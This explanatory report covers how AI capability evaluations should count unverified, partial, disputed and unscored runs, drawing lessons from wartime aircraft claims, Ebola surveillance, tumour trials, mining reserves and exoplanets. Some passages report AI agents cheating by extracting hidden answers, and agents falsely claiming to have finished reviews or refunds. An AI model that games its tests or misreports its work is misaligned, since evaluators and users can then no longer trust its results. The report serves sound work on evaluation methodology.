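# Counting Unverified and Partial Successes in AI Capability Evaluations

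## The outcomes between success and failure

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do in an area such as programming, mathematics or laboratory biology. The evaluator gives the system tasks, checks the results and reports how often the system succeeded. Typical reasons for running one include comparing models and judging whether a model could help with cyberattacks, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union.

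A task is a single problem with a stated criterion for success, for instance "repair this program so that it handles empty passwords". A run is one attempt by the system at the task, from start to submission or stop. The systems under test are often agents, which are language models that work in a loop, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and choose their own next step. After the run, a verifier decides whether it succeeded. The verifier can be a test suite (a set of small programs that run the submitted code), a second language model that grades by a rubric, a human expert, or a proof checker, which checks a formal mathematical argument line by line. Its decision is the verdict, and the success rate is the share of runs with a verdict of success. Terms vary between groups. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, uses "trial" for a run and "grader" for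 a verifier.

An AI system's claim that it completed a task does not establish that it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent says at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of agent tests, has one label for failed runs in which the agent declared the job done without any substantive check, and another for those in which the agent's own check passed but the verifier gave a score of zero. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems whose solutions they had kept unpublished. Scientific American reported that language models produced a confident proof for every problem in the group's own trials, but only two of the proofs were correct.

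### Two questions in one score

Most evaluations of agents report only whether each run passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object that this discards the actions and reasoning that led to the result. It also discards information about how much of the task the agent completed. In a run recorded only as a zero, the agent may have done nothing useful, nine tenths of the job, or the whole job if the grading program crashed.

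The zero score conflates how much of the task the run completed with how good the evidence of completion is. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) assesses the two separately. Whether an agent reached its goal is determined by replaying the run and checking the true final state, which the agent cannot see. Whether anyone could certify the success depends on all the states of the world that fit the public observations. For example, a payment may go through but its confirmation may get lost, leaving a visible record that fits a failed payment equally well. Evaluators outside a simulation often have only the visible record.

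*EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday online work such as finding a flat within a budget, makes a similar separation on a smaller scale. If an agent supports a claim with a web page that the verifier cannot open, the result is an "unverified finding" rather than a factual rejection. Partial fulfilment gets its own score, 3 out of 5. The final score may not preserve the separation, though, because the grading model takes unverified findings into account when it sets the score. A reader who sees only a 3 may not know whether the work was incomplete or the verifier could not open a page.

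Setting the two questions against each other gives a small grid.

| How much of the task the run completed | A check has shown it | No check has shown it |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | Verified success: a patch passes the test suite chosen beforehand. Disputed success: a patch passes because the agent copied the expected answers from a hidden file. | Unconfirmed success: a long proof reads well, but no expert has worked through it. |
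| Part of it | Partial completion: an agent directing a laboratory robot copies and purifies the right DNA fragment, then fails to insert it into the bacteria. | (no separate name) |
| None of it | Failure: a patch leaves the bug exactly as it was. | |
| Unknown | | Unscored run: the instrument that should measure the yield breaks down, and the grading ends without a verdict. |

A *verified success* is a run that met the full success criterion and passed the check fixed in advance. It is verified only to the extent of what the check tested. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean version does not correspond to the written proof, according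 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, in which case the computer verified that solution but not the written proof.

An *unconfirmed success* is a run that appears to have met the full criterion but has not passed the check. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of proofs like those it submitted is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company judged at least five of its ten attempts likely correct after expert feedback, but experts had found an error in one it had been confident about and were still examining several more. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 added many more unconfirmed successes, since only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean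 version, by the count in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A result can be unconfirmed without being doubtful, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of these to prove correct or repairable. However, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

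A *partial completion* is a run shown to have achieved some, but not all, of what the task required. Anthropic describes a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, and calls this meaningfully better than an agent that fails at once. Partial completion needs evidence, just as full completion does. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing agents, gives partial credit only for verified progress. This explains the unnamed cell in the grid. If an agent stops early and claims to have finished three of five stages, the run is not a full success whether or not the claim is true, so evaluators need to check the claim only if they give partial credit.

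An *unscored run* is one for which grading produced no verdict. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation software with four possible results: success, failure, unknown and error. The software records "unknown" when a check finds no final state to examine, and "error" when it cannot read a grading model's answer. A cruder program would enter a zero for both. Anthropic likewise advises evaluators to let a grading model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to judge. The term *unsettled run* covers both unscored runs and unconfirmed successes, because the true outcome of each is unknown.

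A *disputed success* reached the passing state by means the task did not allow. It shares a cell with the verified success because nobody doubts that the tests passed; the dispute is over whether passing that way counts. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, calls a run "cheating" when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one such run, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. How an evaluator counts these runs can greatly change the result. METR estimated the length of task that this model completes half the time at about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs dropped, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes.

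A run can also be both unconfirmed and disputed. First Proof forbade human help, but OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model along the way, which The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls rule-breaking. An expert's approval of such a proof would confirm the mathematics but would not resolve the complaint about the rules.

The remaining outcome is *failure*, where the check shows that the run achieved nothing the task gives credit for. A strict pass-or-fail rule also counts partial completions as failures.

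### Twenty runs and four success rates

Suppose an evaluator runs an AI system 20 times on one task. Eight runs are verified successes, three are unconfirmed successes, four are partial completions and five are failures. The evaluator could report at least four different success rates, depending on whether the unconfirmed successes and partial completions count as successes.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Rate |
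|---|---|---|
| Verified successes, out of all runs | 8 / 20 | 40% |
| Verified successes, after dropping the unconfirmed runs | 8 / 17 | 47% |
| Verified and unconfirmed successes, out of all runs | 11 / 20 | 55% |
| The same, plus half credit for each partial completion | (11 + 2) / 20 | 65% |

The system did the same things in every row, and none of the four rules is unusual. The software that Arora and colleagues describe reports success rates over all cases and over decided cases, here 40% and 47%. *Agentic Commerce World* discards a run when the evaluation system fails or cannot verify what happened, which gives the second row. Half credit is a default in some evaluation software.

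The first three rates differ only in the assumption made about three runs. The rate is 40% if all three are failures and 55% if all three are successes. Dropping them gives 47%, but quoting that rate for the system still assumes that the missing runs would have succeeded about as often as the other 17, so that one or two of the three were real successes. That assumption is odd, because a run enters this group only if it looks like a success.

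The 65% is the share of runs that finished plus partial credit for those that did not. A system that got halfway in all 20 runs and never finished would score 50% by this rule, and a reader who took that for a success rate would expect the system to finish half the time.

### The outcome of a run and the success rate of a system

A run's outcome is fixed when the run ends, even if nobody knows it yet. If a run produces a proof that nobody has read, the proof is already right or wrong, and an expert who reads it next month will learn which. Going back to examine the saved output or log is a *re-check*. A *re-run* is a new attempt at the same task by the same system. It produces a new proof, so it doesn't show whether the first one was right.

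A system's success rate is the chance that it would succeed if it attempted the task again under the same conditions. Evaluators can't observe this rate directly. They have to estimate it from the 20 runs, which would still be only a sample even if every verdict were correct. The estimate is imprecise. If a system's true rate is 40% and its runs are independent, it will produce exactly eight successes in 20 runs only about 18% of the time, and fewer than six or more than ten about a quarter of the time. This is why NAAIMES tells evaluators to run each test item several times and to report the uncertainty along with the score.

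The example contains two kinds of doubt. An expert with enough time could settle whether the three unconfirmed runs succeeded, but the evaluator would still have only 20 runs from which to estimate the success rate. A thousand more runs would make that estimate much more precise without settling whether those three had succeeded. It also matters which tasks the rate is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Twenty runs of one task provide very little evidence about the latter.

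One correct proof is enough to prove a theorem, however many attempts failed first, but it is little evidence of how often the system gets things right. OpenAI gave the model behind the October manuscripts roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by the 4,000 problems would not give a success rate, because several manuscripts can belong to one result, OpenAI chose which results to publish, and more than half of the main results had no formal check. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

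### What a wrong count costs

Scoring a partial success as a full one overstates what the system can do. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The model had done a useful literature search, but the claim implied that it had solved the problems itself, which is a much harder task.

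Errors that lower scores attract less notice, and they can be very large. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grading marked "96.12" wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…". After repairs to the test, and with less restrictive software around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test that simulates airline customer service. When they excluded those tasks, the share of tasks that a model could be expected to complete five times out of five rose, on average, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

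In a test of airline booking, such a mistake leads somebody to pass over a good product. The mistake is more serious when the test is meant to show whether a model can break into a computer network. Under a pass-or-fail rule, an attack that gets through four stages out of five scores zero, and so does a complete attack whose log the grader could not read. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent may demonstrate dangerous capabilities in a run that fails.

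Counting every unproven run as a failure is therefore strict only towards claims of success. A firm that wants to give the system the task in the example has good reason to start from the eight verified successes. But if the task were an attack on a power grid, an evaluator who counted the three unconfirmed runs as failures because nobody had checked them would run a considerable risk of underestimating the system.

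## How other fields record results they could not confirm

Like evaluators of AI systems, people in other fields have had to publish counts before they could check everything in them. In 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) announced within hours of the fighting how many German aircraft it had shot down, basing much of the count on what pilots remembered seeing. Health ministries publish counts of Ebola patients while blood samples are still on their way to a laboratory. Cancer researchers, oil and mining companies, and astronomers who look for planets around other stars have similar difficulties. All of them sort their results into named categories of certainty, but they differ in whether they allow the categories to be added together and in how easily they can recheck a result.

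### Aircraft claims in the Battle of Britain

In August 1940, during the Battle of Britain, British and German accounts of their air losses differed so much that a member of Parliament asked how the RAF checked its figures. The Air Secretary, Sir Archibald Sinclair, replied that the RAF counted an enemy aircraft as "certainly destroyed" if someone had seen it hit the ground or sea, break up in the air or go down in flames (Hansard, 1940). An aircraft was "probably destroyed" if it had left the fight in a state that made its loss a reasonable conclusion, and "damaged" if, for instance, its engines had stopped.

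An intelligence officer at each station questioned the pilots when they landed, and again in doubtful cases, rather than leaving them to grade their own claims. The squadrons then sent their numbers for the three categories to the Air Ministry, which announced only the aircraft "certainly destroyed". The RAF also kept the categories separate in its records. A weekly return from October 1940, held by the National Archives, lists 51 German aircraft destroyed, 28 probably destroyed and 27 damaged, with no combined total.

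The RAF had written criteria, an adjudicator other than the claimant, separate columns for each category of claim, and a headline figure restricted to the strongest category. Its count for 15 September 1940, the best-known day of the Battle of Britain, was still more than three times too high. It claimed 185 aircraft destroyed, but the Luftwaffe had lost 56, according to the historian Alfred Price.

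Double counting caused much of the trouble. Nine pilots from five squadrons each claimed the same bomber, which crashed beside Victoria Station in London, and the day's total included all nine claims. It was the only bomber that came down within 20 miles of central London in that action. All nine claims could have met the written standard, since the aircraft did crash in full view of the city. The criteria described the evidence needed to show that an aircraft was lost, but they included no way to check whether two pilots had claimed the same one.

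The intelligence officers each accepted their own pilots' accounts, and nobody further up had time to compare them. The RAF Museum's *Citizen Airman 2* describes how two officers at the Uxbridge headquarters collated the claims that had arrived by seven in the evening so that the BBC could broadcast a total at nine. An AI evaluator can also count one success several times. If ten runs each find the same real flaw in a program, all ten verdicts are correct, but the system has found only one flaw.

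Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, conceded in his despatch on the battle (The London Gazette, 1946) that pilots overstated their claims and that two of them sometimes fired at the same aircraft without knowing it. He thought that this "can fairly be balanced" by the "probable" and "damaged" aircraft that never got home, which the headline figure left out.

The Air Ministry had used a similar argument during the battle, in a bulletin carried by the Evening Post's *Significant Figure* (1940). On 4 October the British had claimed three aircraft destroyed and two probables, and the Germans admitted to losing five. The ministry took these five aircraft as proof that probables were generally real losses, and suggested that a frank German admission for busier days might be startling. It mentioned the day of the 185 claims, which had also produced 42 probables and 75 damaged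 aircraft. But adding the probables to that day's claims gives 227, about four times the true loss.

In 1947 the government told Parliament that the RAF had claimed 2,692 aircraft destroyed over the whole battle, while German records showed 1,733 destroyed and 643 damaged, according to Hansard's *Battle of Britain Enemy Losses*. The claims were about 55% too high, even though the German figure for aircraft destroyed included all the damaged aircraft that failed to get home. The RAF claimed fewer aircraft than the Germans lost in the quieter opening and closing phases but far more in the heavy fighting between them, so no single correction factor would have worked for both. An evaluator who measures how often a verifier errs on easy tasks should be similarly wary of applying that rate to hard ones.

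Overclaiming also distorted a comparison of tactics. Some RAF commanders favoured the "Big Wing", in which five squadrons attacked together. On 15 September its pilots claimed 52 aircraft, more than a quarter of the day's total. Price could confirm only five of these, plus two shared with other units. Those seven were about 13% of the wing's claims, against roughly 30% for the RAF as a whole. Duplicate claims were especially likely with so many fighters around the same bombers. Price concludes that these claims led people to overrate the tactic for years, and that the wing destroyed somewhat fewer aircraft than the same squadrons would have done in ones and twos. The comparison would still have been valid if every unit had overclaimed by the same proportion.

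### Suspected and confirmed cases of Ebola

Doctors who suspect Ebola must isolate the patient and trace contacts before laboratory results arrive, so the surveillance system needs a category for people who may turn out to have something else. The World Health Organization's *Ebola virus outbreak toolbox* (2024) suggests four categories for use in an outbreak.

| Category | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Sudden high fever and contact with a case or with a sick or dead animal; or sudden high fever and at least three listed symptoms, such as headache or vomiting; or unexplained bleeding; or a sudden unexplained death |
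| Probable | A suspected case whom a clinician has evaluated; or a suspected case who died before anyone could take a specimen, and who had a link to a confirmed case |
| Confirmed | A suspected or probable case with a positive laboratory result |
| Non-case | A suspected or probable case with a negative laboratory result |

None of the RAF's three categories is equivalent to "non-case". This category lets investigators remove a suspected case from the list, and it distinguishes "tested and negative" from "not yet tested".

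Case counts in a 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo changed greatly as suspected cases were tested. In a bulletin of 29 May, WHO (2026) listed 906 suspected cases there and, separately, 125 confirmed ones. Laboratories had analysed 648 samples, and about 19% were positive. Four days after the date of those figures, the country had 116 suspected cases and 321 confirmed ones, according to AFP's *WHO revises suspected Ebola cases in DR Congo from 906 to 116* (2026). WHO spokesman Christian Lindmeier said tests had ruled out many of the suspected patients, some of whom had malaria or meningitis.

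Adding the two columns would have given a total of 1,031 cases, and 437 four days later. The total would have fallen by more than half while confirmed cases more than doubled. Most of that fall would have come from checking, but a reader who saw only the total might well have thought the outbreak was ending.

The suspected cases also had a higher death rate, about 25% compared with 14% for the confirmed cases. This may be partly because a sudden unexplained death is enough by itself to make someone a suspected case. Evaluators should expect a similar difference between unconfirmed and confirmed successes, since the longest and most ambitious attempts are the hardest to check and may make up a disproportionate share of the unconfirmed ones.

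Some of the people removed from the suspected list had not tested negative and may well have had Ebola. The earlier figures included 223 suspected deaths, but the new ones had no such category. Le Poidevin and Rigby (2026), in *WHO says suspected Ebola cases drop to 116 after hundreds ruled out*, quote the American public health agency, the CDC, as saying that the Congolese ministry had removed both the cases it had ruled out and the suspected deaths still under investigation. Lindmeier told reporters that many of these people had died some time before and that in many cases nobody could exhume their bodies for testing.

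In its next bulletin, WHO (2026) led with confirmed cases only. It gave a fatality rate of 17.7% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and warned that this was probably too low, because many deaths from before the outbreak was declared were still under investigation. Counting only confirmed results makes each counted result more reliable, but it can bias the total if some kinds of result are harder to confirm than others. For neighbouring Uganda, the bulletin lists one probable case, a patient who had died, alongside the 19 confirmed cases. AI evaluators need a similar permanent category for runs whose output or log no longer exists, because further checking cannot change how those runs are classified.

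A confirmed count also depends on how much checking people do. Confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose by 390 between the two bulletins, partly because laboratories were working through a backlog of samples. WHO noted on its charts that newly reported cases were not necessarily new infections. Similarly, a company that hires more expert graders will report more verified successes from the same set of runs, without any improvement in its model.

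Revisions of this kind are possible only if somebody can follow each case. On 22 May, WHO (2026) recommended that the affected countries maintain a line list, a table with one row per patient, for suspected, probable and confirmed cases. Global.health compiles its own line list from public sources (*Ebola BVD*, 2026). After the end of May, the official reports gave suspected cases only as totals for a province or the whole country, so Global.health's curators could not find out which of the 906 suspected cases had since tested positive or negative. In July their list still contained all 906, with a warning to treat them as a partial snapshot from an earlier date.

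The category names and their meanings vary between health agencies. The UK Health Security Agency's *Epidemiological case definitions for Ebola disease and Marburg disease* calls its weakest category "possible". For a confirmed case, it requires a positive PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. WHO also accepts an antibody test, so a patient with antibodies but no PCR result would be confirmed under WHO's definition but not the UK agency's. A count of "confirmed" patients or evaluation runs should therefore be published with its definition.

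### Tumours that have to shrink twice

In cancer drug trials, doctors can often repeat their measurements. Most trials of drugs for solid tumours use RECIST 1.1, a set of rules from 2009. Before treatment, a radiologist selects several tumours and adds up their diameters. A complete response means that all of them have disappeared. A partial response means that the sum has fallen by at least 30%.

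Measurement error matters most near such a threshold. Suppose the diameters add up to 100 mm before treatment and 72 mm afterwards. This 28% reduction is not a response, but if the radiologist measures 69 mm by mistake, the patient counts as a responder. Patients have scans every few weeks and the trial records their best result, so each patient has several chances to cross the threshold by error. RECIST therefore requires a second scan, generally at least four weeks later, in trials that have no randomised control group and use the response rate as their main outcome. If the tumours no longer meet the criterion at the second scan, the patient usually counts as having stable disease.

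Under RECIST, randomised trials do not need a second scan to confirm a response. They compare two groups, and if measurement error creates false responses at the same rate in both, the error does not cause the difference between them. According to RECIST, independent review of the scans matters more without the second scan, especially if the doctors know which patients received the drug. A doctor who hopes the drug works may read those patients' scans more favourably.

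Evaluators can use the same distinction. An unconfirmed count is not good enough to state how often an AI model succeeds, but it may be good enough to compare two models on the same tasks, as long as the verifier is equally likely to pass a failed attempt from either. That condition is hard to meet, because a model that writes more persuasive proofs may get more undeserved passes from a grading model, just as the Big Wing was credited with more undeserved victories.

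Researchers add complete and partial responses together to get the objective response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrank by at least 30%. They can do this because the two categories differ in how much the tumours shrank but rest on evidence of the same quality. For the same reason, an evaluator can add the 8 verified successes and the 4 partial completions in the example of 20 runs, and report that at least 12 runs, or 60%, completed some part of the task. The sum of the 8 verified and 3 unconfirmed successes has no such clear meaning, because it mixes what the evaluator has shown with what the evaluator suspects.

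### When companies may add uncertain quantities

The oil industry adds together quantities of different certainty, which it can do because it attaches a probability to each total. The Petroleum Resources Management System, a standard maintained by the Society of Petroleum Engineers and other professional bodies, divides the oil that a company expects to recover into proved, probable and possible reserves. When estimators use probabilities, there should be at least a 90% chance that the field will yield the proved quantity or more, at least a 50% chance for proved and probable reserves together, and at least a 10% chance for all three.

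An oil field might have 100 million barrels of proved reserves, 60 million of probable and 40 million of possible. The industry quotes 100 million as "1P", 160 million as "2P" and 200 million as "3P". An investor who sees 160 million labelled "2P" knows that it is a middle estimate, and that the field is about as likely to exceed it as to fall short.

An evaluator who reports 11 successes in the 20 runs without comment is presenting the equivalent of 3P as the result. A middle estimate would require evidence about how many such unconfirmed successes turn out to be real.

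Canada has a stricter rule for mining companies. It introduced National Instrument 43-101 in 2001, after the collapse of Bre-X, a company whose reported gold deposit in Indonesia was based on samples to which somebody had added gold. The rule divides mineral resources into measured, indicated and inferred, in decreasing order of geological evidence. Estimates must come from a "qualified person", an engineer or geoscientist with relevant experience and professional standing. Under section 2.2 of the 2011 version, a company must report each category separately. It may add measured and indicated resources together, but must not add inferred resources to either.

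The rule bars a company only from including inferred resources in the total, because the evidence for them is too thin to plan a mine on. This holds even though, according to the Canadian mining institute's definitions, on which the rule relies, one can reasonably expect most inferred resources to move up to "indicated" with further exploration. Similarly, an evaluator may say that all three unconfirmed successes are probably genuine without counting them with the eight that passed the check.

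### Planets that nobody has seen

Astronomers find most planets around other stars indirectly. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light, so a telescope records a small dip in brightness with every orbit. Such a signal makes the object only a candidate planet, because two stars that eclipse each other can produce a similar dip.

Astronomers can confirm a candidate planet with an independent kind of measurement, usually by detecting the slight wobble that its gravity causes in the star, which also lets them estimate its mass. Many of the stars are too faint for that, and in those cases astronomers can validate the candidate statistically. They calculate how likely every other explanation of the signal is, and accept the candidate as a planet only if the chance of a false alarm is below a threshold, commonly 1%.

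In 2016, NASA announced the largest batch of validated planets, using data from its Kepler telescope. Of 4,302 candidates, 1,284 newly passed the threshold and 984 had already passed by other methods. Another 1,327 were more likely than not to be planets, and 707 were more likely to be something else. NASA counted none of the 1,327 as planets, although by its own estimate more than half of them were.

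NASA's Exoplanet Archive includes validated planets in its total of confirmed ones and lists candidates separately. In effect, it adds together two categories with different kinds of evidence once both have met a high enough standard. Each of the 1,284 validated planets has a false-alarm probability of up to 1%, so as many as 13 can be expected to be mistakes. In 2022 astronomers at MIT found that three of Kepler's supposed planets were far too large and were probably small stars. Better estimates of the host stars' sizes were enough to correct the old result without waiting for another orbit.

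### What a second look can show

The fields differ most in what remains available after the first observation.

| Field | Who decides | Which categories people add | What they can examine later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft claims | Intelligence officers | None | Wreckage and enemy records, but not the battle |
| Ebola cases | Clinicians and laboratories | None in the bulletins of May 2026 | The patient or a specimen, if either is available |
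| Tumour response | Trial doctors or independent radiologists | Complete and partial responses | The same tumours, which may have changed, and the old scans |
| Oil reserves | Reserves specialists | All three, with a label for each total | The same field, through drilling and production |
| Mineral resources | A qualified person | Measured and indicated, never inferred | The same deposit, through drilling |
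| Planets | Research teams | Validated and confirmed, never candidates | The same star, and the old data |

Investigators can't rerun an air battle to see whether a particular bomber crashed, but they can look for traces. By Price's count, 35 of the 56 German aircraft lost on 15 September came down on English soil. That wreckage was already on the ground while the RAF's claim of 185 was still news. Had the RAF been able to compare the two, it would have had to suppose that the other 150 aircraft had fallen into the sea.

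Like an air battle, a run by an AI system happens once, and a second attempt is a different event. But the run usually leaves much better traces than an air battle did. If the evaluator has saved the proof, the program or the complete log, an expert can examine the same object a year later. This re-check is like a second look at the same star. In one way it is easier than a second scan, because a saved file does not change, whereas a tumour may grow or shrink between scans.

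A re-run is closer to giving the drug to another patient than to doing the second scan, which examines the same patient.

A result can be re-checked only if the evidence survives, so preserving it is more urgent for some tasks than for others. A mathematical proof contains all the evidence needed to check it. When an agent's task is to change the settings of a live server, however, the evidence is the server's state, which may be different an hour later. An evaluator who saves only the agent's closing message is left with the agent's own account of what it did, much like a pilot's report.

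### Which rules carry over

All of these fields fix their criteria in advance. The RAF's experience shows that the criteria should state what counts as one unit, how to recognise duplicates, and what evidence each unit needs. They also need a category for cases where the evidence never arrives, as the WHO definitions have for patients who died before anyone could take a specimen.

An independent adjudicator is a weaker safeguard than it seems if it sees only the claimant's account. The intelligence officers were independent of the pilots but mostly had only the pilots' stories to go on. A laboratory, by contrast, can test a blood sample without relying on the patient's description of the symptoms. A grading model that reads an agent's own summary has the same limitation as the intelligence officers. Inspecting the files the agent produced brings its check closer to the laboratory's test.

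Separate columns take little effort to add, and they let readers with different purposes use the same report. The RAF wanted a figure that the public could believe, so it announced only its strongest category. Ebola surveillance teams include as many possible cases as they can, because missing an Ebola patient does far more harm than isolating somebody with malaria. AI evaluators have both kinds of reader, including firms that want to use a system and governments that worry about what it could attack.

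Dated revisions need to include decreases as well as increases. The RAF first announced 175 aircraft shot down on 15 September and raised the figure to 185 a couple of days later, but the public did not see a lower figure until after the war. Suppose an evaluator publishes the 20 runs in March, and in April an expert finds that two of the three unconfirmed successes are correct and that the third achieved nothing the task gives credit for. The April report should then show 10 verified successes, 4 partial completions and 6 failures, and should state which runs were reclassified and when. Otherwise, a reader comparing the two reports could think that the system had improved from 8 successes to 10.

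AI systems sometimes cheat, and here the analogy with other fields fails. Tumours and stars do not try to deceive the people measuring them, and even the RAF's pilots seem to have made their false claims honestly. The categories in these fields grade the strength of the evidence that something happened, so they have no place for a success that is disputed because the system cheated, where that evidence may be perfect. The nearest parallel is Bre-X, where the laboratory could measure the gold in the samples quite accurately, but the gold had got there by fraud.

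## Fixing in advance what counts as success and how it will be checked

Before the first run, an evaluator should write down what counts as a full success, which methods the task forbids, which verifier will decide, and what evidence moves a run from unconfirmed to verified. After the runs, the evaluator can see which choices would raise the model's score. Anthropic describes a run in which Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, although the customer got a better result than the test's designers had planned. If the criterion was fixed in advance, the run counts as a failure, and the evaluator can repair the task before the next round.

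Some evaluators would prefer a low score, because a developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities may have to delay the model if it scores well. Guidelines that METR published in March 2024 let evaluators drop or repeat runs that failed for trivial reasons, such as a crash. But if dropping or repeating runs makes the score much lower, METR treats this as evidence that somebody has gamed the evaluation.

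### Writing the criterion

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a run. The task description should include everything the verifier checks. If it doesn't specify where to save a script, and the tests check only one folder, a correct script can fail. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution and confirming that it passes. This shows that the task is possible, but the verifier may still reject every other correct solution.

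The list of forbidden means has to be explicit because agents often work in conditions where a sensible person would take the shortcut. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent working on open-source software several times found the human programmer's finished solution on GitHub, which hosts the projects' code. METR excluded those runs. But a programmer who found a ready-made fix at work would be right to use it, so a task that forbids this should say so.

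The description of the verifier should be exact enough for someone else to use the same one. For a grading model, it should include the version, the prompt and the material the model is given. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study by Chou of models that grade code quality. The models' grades agreed only moderately, and the attitude expressed in the prompt had a large effect on them. Chou concluded that one such grader cannot stand in for another.

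The rule for moving a run from unconfirmed to verified needs a deadline, since the expert checking it may fall ill or give up on a proof after a week. Without a deadline, the evaluator will be tempted to count the unconfirmed run as a success because nobody has found anything wrong with it.

### What each verifier can establish

The table runs from the weakest evidence of success to the strongest.

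| Verifier | What a pass can establish | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own report | The system claims to have finished | It claims work it did not do | Almost nothing |
| Grading model | The result looks right to another model | It believes a confident account of a failure | Usually small |
| Automated tests | The result behaves correctly in the cases tested | They miss untested faults, or reject a valid solution of an unexpected kind | High to write, low to run |
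| Review of the log | The agent did the work, and by permitted means | The reviewer misses a step in a long log | Small with a model, hours with a person |
| Expert review | The result meets the standards of the field | Experts disagree | Hours or days of skilled work |
| Independent reproduction | The result holds when another team rebuilds it | Both teams share the same faulty assumption | Up to the cost of the original work, or more |
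| Formal proof checking | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement differs from the intended one | High to translate, low to check |

The order is only a rough guide, because these verifiers check different things. Reading the log cannot show that a program works, but it is the best way to discover that the agent copied the answer. A proof checker, though extremely reliable, cannot check a flight booking. Most evaluations therefore need more than one kind of verifier.

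The system's own report should rank last as evidence of success. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review every file in a folder. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that occurred only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The reports are still of some use when an agent admits to a gap, as happened in 152 runs, because a reviewer then knows where to look.

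A second model that reads the record of a run is often only a slightly better verifier. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer service, where the database shows whether the agent issued the refund. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in nearly half of the runs they failed. Advani asked five grading models to judge a sample of the conversations. Given one real success and one false one, a grader that guessed would pick out the false one half of the time. No combination of model and prompt did better than 65% on this measure, even with the full task specification. The graders took confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had done the work. A simple program trained to look for telltale words reached 83%, so the conversations contained usable clues.

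Grading models also make errors that favour some systems over others. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares their verdicts with those of experts on 1,106 runs by four web-browsing agents. The graders accepted as successes an average of 12.4% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Within the same task, they were more likely to accept a failure by a stronger agent. A grader's mistakes may therefore not cancel out when an evaluator compares two models.

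### Code that passes its tests

Evaluators of programming agents have relied heavily on automated tests because persuasive language does not affect the results. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark in this area, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent submits a patch (a change to the code) and succeeds if the patch passes tests that the agent has not seen.

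METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares this standard with that of maintainers, the people who decide which changes such projects accept. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches covered 95 problems, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests.

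The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, or 34.9 points lower without the adjustment.

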